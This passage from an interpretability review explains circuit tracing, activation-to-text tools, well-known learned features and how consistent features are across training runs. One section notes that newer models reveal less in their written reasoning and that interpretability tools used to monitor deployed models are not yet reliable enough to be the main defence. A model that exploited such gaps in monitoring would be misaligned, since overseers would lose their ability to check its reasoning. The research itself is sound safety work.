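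Ameisen and co-workers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to map the connections between features for a single prompt. The method treats the active features as points in a diagram and calculates how much each one contributes to features in later layers. If an earlier feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a later one has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. Removing the weak connections leaves a diagram of the main steps, which researchers can test by ablating or steering the features in it. Goodfire's researchers checked the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* by trying it on a mechanism that was already understood.

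The researcher has to choose the prompt but doesn't have to guess the steps. But a diagram can contain only features that are in the dictionary, so a step that the dictionary misses or splits will be missing or split in the diagram. A diagram for one prompt may also not apply to another.

### Turning activity into text

More recent tools describe activity in words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, links activity in the middle of a model to the words that activity would make the model more likely to produce. It averages the effects of small changes in activity over many positions in a text. Some positions give very noisy results, so a later version, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. This version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's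 reasoning.

A natural language autoencoder writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to recover the activation, h′. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − h′‖² small. The researchers report the share of variation explained,

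1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that is no help at all scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method requires less guessing than the others, since the researcher doesn't need to name a property, choose a neuron or interpret a list of examples. It can also help explain where a behaviour came from. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

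But the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable mainly because both copies were first trained on summaries of text. Descriptions often include false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

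Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

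### Where the methods stand in late 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. A full explanation had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

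Developers increasingly need to inspect models' internal activity, partly because the written reasoning of the newest models reveals less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that turn activity into text are making good progress, and Anthropic already uses them to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

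Researchers are still developing dictionaries. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described a version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. But dictionaries are unlikely to produce a complete list of a large model's features soon, so researchers won't be able to check a theory that claims to predict all of them. Existing methods can check a more limited prediction, that a particular feature will form and have a particular effect on the output.

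## Features that were discovered only after training

Researchers discovered many of the best-known learned features by inspecting a trained network, finding something they hadn't predicted, and explaining it afterwards. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant and writes that "the exact structure which emerges is unpredictable". Whether he is right depends on what the researchers had expected, how they found the feature, whether changing it changed the output, and whether anyone has since derived it from the data or the network's design. People often leave out these details when they retell the discoveries.

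### A neuron for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed text one character at a time, updating the same 4,096 neurons after each character. Its only task was to predict the next character, and the reviews were not labeled as positive or negative.

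The researchers hoped the network would learn a representation of sentiment. They suspected that earlier networks had done poorly on reviews because they were trained on novels, so they trained theirs on product reviews. But they weren't sure that such a low-level task would produce such a high-level concept.

In "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever looked for a representation of sentiment by training a probe on a network's activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights towards zero. Using only the one neuron that stood out, they classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 neurons together. They had hoped the network would learn sentiment but had not foreseen that a single neuron would carry nearly all the information about it.

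They then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. The network produced positive reviews when the value was +1 and negative ones when it was −1, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. The neuron therefore affects the sentiment of the output and doesn't merely correlate with it.

Radford and colleagues left open why the neuron forms, and nobody has derived it since. With hindsight, though, we can explain part of it in the same way as the belief states of toy networks. A review's overall verdict affects its wording throughout, so an ideal predictor should keep track of the odds that the review is positive. If we treat the words as independent once the verdict is fixed, each new word changes the odds by

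new odds = old odds × P(word | positive) / P(word | negative).

Suppose the odds of a review being positive start out even, "love" is four times as common in positive reviews, and "broken" is eight times as common in negative ones. After both words, the odds are 4 to 8, or 1 to 2. The predictor needs only this one number, however long the review is.

A theorist could therefore have predicted a one-dimensional sentiment feature in 2017. But the feature could have lain along any direction in the space of 4,096 activations, and the argument doesn't explain why it lined up with a neuron.

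### Curves and blurred backgrounds

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and co-workers examined the neurons of InceptionV1 one at a time. Several neurons in an early layer detected curves, each tuned to a different angle. Neuroscientists had already found cells in the monkey visual cortex that respond to curved outlines, so this was not very surprising.

In follow-up work, Cammarata and co-workers tested these neurons on artificial curves and found that each responded less as they rotated the curve away from the angle that activated it most. They also worked out how the neurons combine the outputs of earlier line detectors. To test this account, they set the weights of new neurons by hand, and these responded to curves much as the learned ones did. This is strong evidence about how the detectors work, but it doesn't establish what they contribute to recognising a dog.

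The known curve detectors left gaps between their preferred angles. Curves in photographs can occur at any angle, so we would expect detectors for the missing angles too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found some of them by applying sparse autoencoders to the early layers. They had been hard to spot because they didn't line up with single neurons. In this case, once we know the first few features, we can use the symmetry of the data to work out where to look for more, though nobody has derived the first few from image statistics.

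*Zoom In* also described high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond when one side of a small image patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. The researchers found these less intuitive than curve detectors, but suggested that they help detect the edges of objects. Cameras often focus on an object and blur what is behind it, so a sudden change in detail is a clue to where the object ends. A later study traced the weights and found that these neurons combine detectors of fine detail on one side with detectors of coarse patterns on the other.

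The explanation is plausible, but it came after the discovery, and no one has calculated from photographs that such detectors should form. One could test it by training the same architecture on images that are entirely in focus. If blurred backgrounds are the reason, fewer of these detectors should appear.

### Photographs, drawings and names

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions. One half of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other half does the same with a caption, and training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported that the image half contains neurons for particular people and characters. One neuron responded to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the word "spider".

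This also had a precedent. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. But it was far from certain that a network trained on captions would match the brain in this way.

Goh and co-workers used neurons they had found in CLIP to work out how to fool it. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs. When they wrote dollar signs across a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. One would predict this mistake from the neuron's responses, but the experiment changed the image rather than the neuron, so other parts of the network may have contributed.

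The training objective partly explains the result. Photographs and drawings of Spider-Man tend to have captions that name him, so training pulls the images' representations towards those of similar captions. We would therefore expect a shared Spider-Man direction near the output. This reasoning doesn't establish that single neurons in earlier layers would represent him, or which people would get a neuron, and nobody has derived either.

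### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games, with each move chosen at random from the legal ones. The network was given only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 93.29 per cent of cases before training and in 0.01 per cent afterwards. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

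The researchers had reason to expect an internal board, because Toshniwal and co-workers had found in 2021 that a model trained on chess moves seemed to track the position. So they trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty:

| Probe | Lowest error in any layer, untrained network | Lowest error in any layer, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 per cent | 20.4 per cent |
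| Nonlinear | 25.4 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted its activity until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one square changed. The network's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

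A year later, Neel Nanda and co-workers showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the representation is linear after all. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and a linear probe can read this easily.

The original linear probes failed because colour depends on two things at once. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then, with +1 for black and −1 for white,

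colour = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, for the same reason that neither x₁ nor x₂ alone can be used to predict x₁x₂. A linear probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that did this perfectly but guessed the colours at random would be wrong 23.5 per cent of the time, close to the error rate of Li and colleagues' linear probes.

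The linear representation also made a simpler causal test possible. Instead of adjusting the activity over many steps, Nanda and co-workers added a single vector to it in each layer,

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square and α sets the size of the change. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

The network's use of "mine" and "yours" might have been predictable from the rules of Othello. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between two of one's own. This rule is the same on every turn if discs are labeled "mine" and "yours", but a network that stored black and white would need a separate rule for each player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to alternate between the two players, while people usually picture the board in black and white. The linear probe worked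 even on a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence for an internal board from seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

The form of this feature follows fairly directly from the rules of the game, although nobody has fully derived it. Li and colleagues knew the rules, were studying the right network and were looking for a representation of the board. They missed the linear form because they chose the wrong labels, more from a lack of imagination than a lack of theory.

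### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to write most of the second line without planning its ending and to choose a rhyme only at the last word.

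Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the end of the poem's first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers turned down the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". The words before the ending also changed, so the early activity helps shape the whole line.

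This is the only case here in which researchers had openly said they expected a feature to be absent. They reasoned from how the model produces text, but reasoning from the training data might have led them to the right answer. A human poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" will choose earlier words that lead up to it. A network that estimates the likely rhyme in advance can therefore predict those earlier words better, and training reinforces this at every word of the line. Nobody has calculated from a collection of poems how large this advantage is, or how much training a model would need before estimating the rhyme became useful.

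### Counting characters in a line

Some text has lines of fixed width, with a line break wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a language model has to keep count of the characters in the current line, even though it receives text as tokens of different lengths.

In 2015, Karpathy and co-workers found a neuron that tracked the position in a line of text, in a recurrent network much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. One could therefore have predicted that a large language model would also represent the number of characters so far in a line. Gurnee and co-workers discovered the shape of this representation only after training, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the counts lie in order along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare it with a similar one for the width of the line, which gives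 the number of characters left. When the researchers changed the model's activity in the dimensions that contain the curve, its predictions of where the line would break also changed.

A winding curve is useful because it keeps neighbouring counts farther apart. Suppose a network has to store the counts from 0 to 100 within a distance of 1 from a central point. On a straight line, neighbouring counts are only 0.02 apart. Along three-quarters of a circle, they are 0.047 apart. If the curve also turns five times as fast in a second pair of dimensions, which accounts for half of the squared distance from the central point, they are about 0.17 apart. The network can then tell 41 characters from 42 much more reliably, although some distant counts end up closer together.

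Karkada and colleagues derived the same kind of curve for historical years from counts of which words occur together, so the shape is no longer unexplained. But their calculation doesn't carry over directly to character positions, because "the 42nd character of the line" isn't a word and has no row in a co-occurrence table, as "1776" does. Someone would first have to work out which statistics to use instead of the table.

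### The cat-and-car neuron

The features so far are all easy to describe once found. *Zoom In* also described an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but this neuron seemed to have no single description.

Researchers took a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a sign of superposition, but they also considered other explanations. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on LessWrong, describes a test of whether the neuron detects something like sleekness. If it does, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, in such experiments the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

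*Zoom In* gave a second piece of evidence, which *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reproduces. A car detector in one layer was connected to many neurons in the next, including some that seemed to detect dogs. The researchers thought that the network had run out of neurons and was storing "car" across several that already detected other things, so that a later layer could recover it.

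In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, rejects both interpretations and now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. He says of the car detector that no later neuron recovers "car" from the combination, that the researchers had never seen another circuit like it, and that he knows of no other published example.

The pointed shape is a better candidate than sleekness because it also fits the neuron's responses to objects that are neither cats nor cars. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times adds that the neuron doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. The earlier experiments had ruled out sleekness, but nobody had thought to test the pointed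 shape.

But a common property is easy to find once someone has seen the examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* defends the essay's approach with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which seem unrelated until one realises that Italy produces them all. The same example could serve as a warning, since a person can find some connection between almost any four things. The pointed-shape theory would be more convincing if someone wrote down a definition of "pointed", chose new images by that definition alone and then measured the neuron's response. HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

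Some of Cammarata's other examples leave less room for interpretation. In one that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr". Decoding has only one right answer, so he couldn't have made the examples fit by describing them more loosely.

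### What the audits measured

The essay claims more broadly that most neurons are like this. Cammarata supports the claim with audits in which roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B and about 70 per cent of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL fit the description.

His 2023 project could interpret 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7 per cent. A neuron counted only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. Having "one main meaning" is a much easier standard to meet, because a neuron can have a clear meaning even if no one can predict how strongly it will respond to each word. With 500 neurons, chance alone would shift the new figure by only about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from how "one main meaning" is defined.

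Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. In November 2026, he and his colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents studied neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. New text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

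The researchers tested the descriptions on text that was not used to write them, which answers part of the objection about hindsight. But telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy. A description such as "active on mentions of Colorado" will pass that test even if the neuron also responds to mentions of Utah. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one role that matters far more than the rest, but they write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". They describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters.

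Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation in terms of its neurons takes no more components than describing it with sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

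Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that neurons might mean something else in combination, and both objections still apply to most of this work. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a good description of every neuron would not tell us what each pair does. Nanda called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes two harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models.

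I think the evidence now favours Cammarata on the narrow question of whether most neurons group related things. It doesn't yet support the hope that describing neurons one by one will explain a whole network.

### Arbitrary packing or branching?

The dispute matters for prediction because the two accounts disagree about what decides which concepts share a neuron.

If superposition is the reason that concepts share neurons, a network combines concepts because they are unrelated and rarely occur together, and many combinations would work equally well. If a network paired 1,000 such concepts at random, the chance of "cat" being paired with "car" would be 1 in 999. As in the toy models, a theorist might predict how many concepts will share neurons and how much they will interfere with each other, but not which concepts will be combined.

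In Cammarata's account, a neuron first responds to one concept and then comes to respond to related ones too. Which concepts it combines would then depend on similarities in the data, which anyone can study before training. For example, a neuron that responds to cats' faces would be more likely to add the fronts of cars, which have a similar outline, than snails' shells.

However, knowing that offshoots will be related isn't enough to predict what they will be. The steps from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" make sense afterwards, but "iy" also occurs in "Riyadh" and "multiyear", so that neuron might have developed towards either of those instead. If there are ten plausible offshoots at each of two steps, there are a hundred possible histories, and the account doesn't yet include a rule for choosing between them.

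Forecasts from early checkpoints might work better. Someone who saw that a neuron detected "iy" early in training could list the most common words and phrases connected with "iy" and predict that the neuron would later respond to some of them. Under superposition, there would be no reason to expect the later responses to be connected with "iy". This test would distinguish the two accounts better than another audit of finished networks, where a skilled interpreter can often find a connection.

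Both accounts allow for the architecture to matter, as it did in Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on LessWrong, summarises an earlier experiment with language models. Replacing the neurons' nonlinear function raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly interpret, from 35 to 60 per cent, without making the model worse. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find. Even so, a developer who knew the design could not predict from it which features will form.

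### How much the surprises prove

Famous discoveries are a biased sample of learned features. Researchers write papers about a neuron for Spider-Man because it is surprising, but few would publish a paper about a language model's feature for Paris. If anyone would have guessed 950 of a network's 1,000 features, most papers might still be about the other 50. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contain many features for cities, foods and chemical elements, and how often a concept appeared in the text predicted well whether it had a feature. A fair estimate of how predictable features are would have to include such ordinary features.

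There are hardly any forecasts to score. For most of these discoveries, nobody tried to predict the feature beforehand, so the lack of a prediction is weak evidence that predicting it was impossible. Some researchers did have expectations. Radford and colleagues hoped to find a sentiment feature and did, and Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board and found one, but both groups were wrong about the form it would take. Only the researchers who studied rhymes were wrong about whether the feature would exist.

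Hindsight causes the opposite bias. The explanations for blurred backgrounds, for "mine" and "yours", and for early rhymes all sound obvious now, but explaining a known feature is much easier than picking it out in advance from all the features that would have sounded equally reasonable. A forecaster in 2014 who knew that photographs have blurred backgrounds could have listed dozens of other clues to where an object ends, and nobody has checked how many of those InceptionV1 uses.

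A feature discovered only after training may still have been predictable, so showing that it was not takes a separate argument. There is one for the frequencies in modular addition, because they are all equivalent for the task and the random seed determines which ones the network learns. There is also one for the position of the sentiment neuron, because the 4,096 neurons are interchangeable before training. No one has produced such an argument for the existence of the sentiment neuron, the curve detectors or the early rhymes.

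## Whether separate training runs learn the same features

A network's features can be predicted from its architecture, data and training settings only if runs that differ just in their random seed learn the same features. If one run develops a sentiment neuron and another doesn't, nobody could have predicted that neuron from the architecture, data and settings, because both runs shared them.

Agreement between training runs isn't sufficient for predicting features before training. Even if every network trained on the product reviews Radford and colleagues used developed a sentiment neuron, theorists might have no way to predict the neuron from the reviews. Agreement would still be useful, because someone could inspect one trained network and expect to find the same features in the next.

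Disagreement between runs limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a feature forms in 70 per cent of runs, a forecaster without the seed can do no better than to predict it every time and be right 70 per cent of the time. Two runs picked at random will then agree about the feature with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

so the rate at which pairs of runs agree reveals the limit. The forecaster could still predict the 70 per cent itself, much as theorists predicted how the frequencies in modular addition would be distributed across neurons.

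Networks can also agree in one respect and differ in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes networks that give the same outputs, use the same algorithm, contain the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their designs differ. This is strong evidence that the models compute similar functions, but they could do so with different internal features.

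### Comparing how networks arrange their inputs

Since neurons are interchangeable, researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number. Instead, they often compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. One measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, finds the k closest neighbours of each input in both networks and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

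Here n is the number of inputs, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the neighbours of input i in the two networks. For example, suppose that three networks each place four photographs along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 20 | 21 |
| Network C | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

With k = 1, networks A and B have an overlap of 1, because in both the cat and dog are nearest to each other, as are the car and bus. But the cat and dog are half as far apart as the car and bus in network A, and four times as far apart in network B. In network C, the dog and car are nearest to each other, so only the cat and bus have the same nearest neighbours as in network A, and the overlap between A and C is 0.5.

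*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 78 image models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more. The paper also compared image models with language models, by giving the image models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the photographs' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the photographs.

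Huh and colleagues propose that all these models are approaching a single representation of the world that the images and text describe. One reason they give is that each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer possible representations for a model that can do many tasks. They acknowledge that differences between kinds of data may limit the convergence. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

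If this hypothesis were fully correct, one could predict a capable model's representation without knowing much about its architecture, or even whether it would be trained on images or text. But how closely the models' representations match depends on the measure used.

### Correcting for size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can appear more similar just because they are larger. One cause is width. Measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, such as linear CKA, give unrelated networks a score above zero, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. With k neighbours and n inputs, its average for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1) whatever their width, or about 1 per cent for 10 neighbours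 and 1,024 inputs.

The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and repeated the whole calculation many times. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

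(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with one image model and one language model. The correlation between the linear CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the original hypothesis implies matching distances, which nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't test.

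*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while measures like CKA are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length of links. It then compares two networks by counting the links their trees share. All three networks in the example above produce the same tree, cat–dog–car–bus, so they agree perfectly by this measure.

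On the same 204 pairs of models, agreement on the tree remained after the correction for size and generally increased with model size, as nearest-neighbour overlap did. Requiring the distances to match as well reduced both kinds of agreement. Under a rule where a 10 per cent mismatch in distance reduces a link's credit by about 61 per cent, the local score fell to 39 per cent of its previous value and the global score to 35 per cent. The models therefore seem to be similar, both locally and globally, in which inputs they group together, but much less similar in how far apart they place them.

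Distances may still be predictable. The models in these comparisons differ in architecture and training data, which alone could explain why their distances differ. Two runs that differ only in the seed might still have almost the same distances. In deep linear networks that start from small weights, the distances between items can be calculated without knowing the seed, and the curves that Karkada and colleagues calculated from word counts matched both word vectors and a language model fairly well. Architecture and data seem more likely to determine a representation's overall geometry than any other aspect of it, and which inputs are neighbours may depend largely on the data.

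### Few neurons recur

Individual neurons are much less consistent. Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT2-medium models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The match could be anywhere in the other network, so differences in neuron order would not have affected the result.

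With so many neurons to search, some high correlations will occur by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search using random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the best correlation they found this way from each neuron's best match. They called a neuron universal if this excess averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 per cent, were universal. In GPT2-small, 4.16 per cent were.

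These neurons are usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter (the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters), and others to medical text, to places in Canada, or to any token that follows a comma. The cutoff of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, however. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on five versions of GPT-2 Small, three-quarters of the way through training, and found that 5.7 per cent of neurons recurred in another version with a cutoff of 0.5, 11.3 per cent with 0.4, and 2.4 per cent with 0.6.

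Nandan and colleagues also found that recurring neurons appear early and mostly last. A quarter of the way through training, 4.7 per cent of neurons already met the standard, and over 80 per cent of those still met it later. Removing the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while they report that removing all the others changed them very little. If this is right, the neurons that are hardest to predict are also the least important. The result is surprising, because the others make up about 94 per cent of the neurons, and someone should check it in other models.

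These models differed only in their seed, so the results limit what can be predicted without it. For most neurons in one of these models, architecture and data don't determine whether another model will have a neuron that responds in the same way, let alone which neuron it will be. But they may determine how many neurons of each type a layer will have. In all five versions of GPT2-medium, neurons that make a group of related tokens more likely, such as year numbers, became increasingly common from about the middle of the network. Near the end, there was a sudden shift towards neurons that make such a group less likely. A theory could aim to predict this pattern without the seed.

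### Directions that differ and spaces that match

Two networks could contain the same features even if none of their neurons match, because they could store those features along different directions. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions, so they seem a natural way to compare runs, but the features they find may also depend on the autoencoder's own random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sets of autoencoders, each on one language model's activations, varying only the random seed within a set. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B,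 with 131,000. Many features that appeared in only one dictionary were still easy to interpret.

The language model was the same every time, so this result can't establish that networks learn different features in different runs, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Only the autoencoder changed, and the features it found depended heavily on how the researchers had set it up. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), autoencoders with only 15 features shared 93.3 per cent of them across five seeds.

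The amount of training data also affects how many features two runs share. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2 per cent of the features strictly matched those of the largest run, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. The smaller runs reconstructed the network's activity almost as well, so an autoencoder can describe that activity well using features that would not appear in another run.

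This can happen because the same space has many possible sets of axes. Suppose that one dictionary contains the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another contains

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

The two sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space, but they share no features under the 0.7 rule because no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other.

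Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that real dictionaries behave in this way. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable directions also lay in much the same lower-dimensional space in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders represented the same information along different axes.

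Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activity is a sum of a few directions, or features, from a fixed list, and that inputs contain these features in every combination. They proved that no other dictionary can then describe the activity exactly and as efficiently. A dictionary with fewer directions would have to use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They also proved that, under further conditions on the data and with the right sparsity, a dictionary too small for the whole list approximately recovers the most common features first.

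From this they predicted that features in small dictionaries should also appear in larger ones. In two large models that turn text into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. If the theory is right, much of the difference between dictionaries is in rarer features, and one could use how common a feature is to predict whether a dictionary will include it. However, the theory starts from the features the trained model already has, so it doesn't predict what the model itself will learn.

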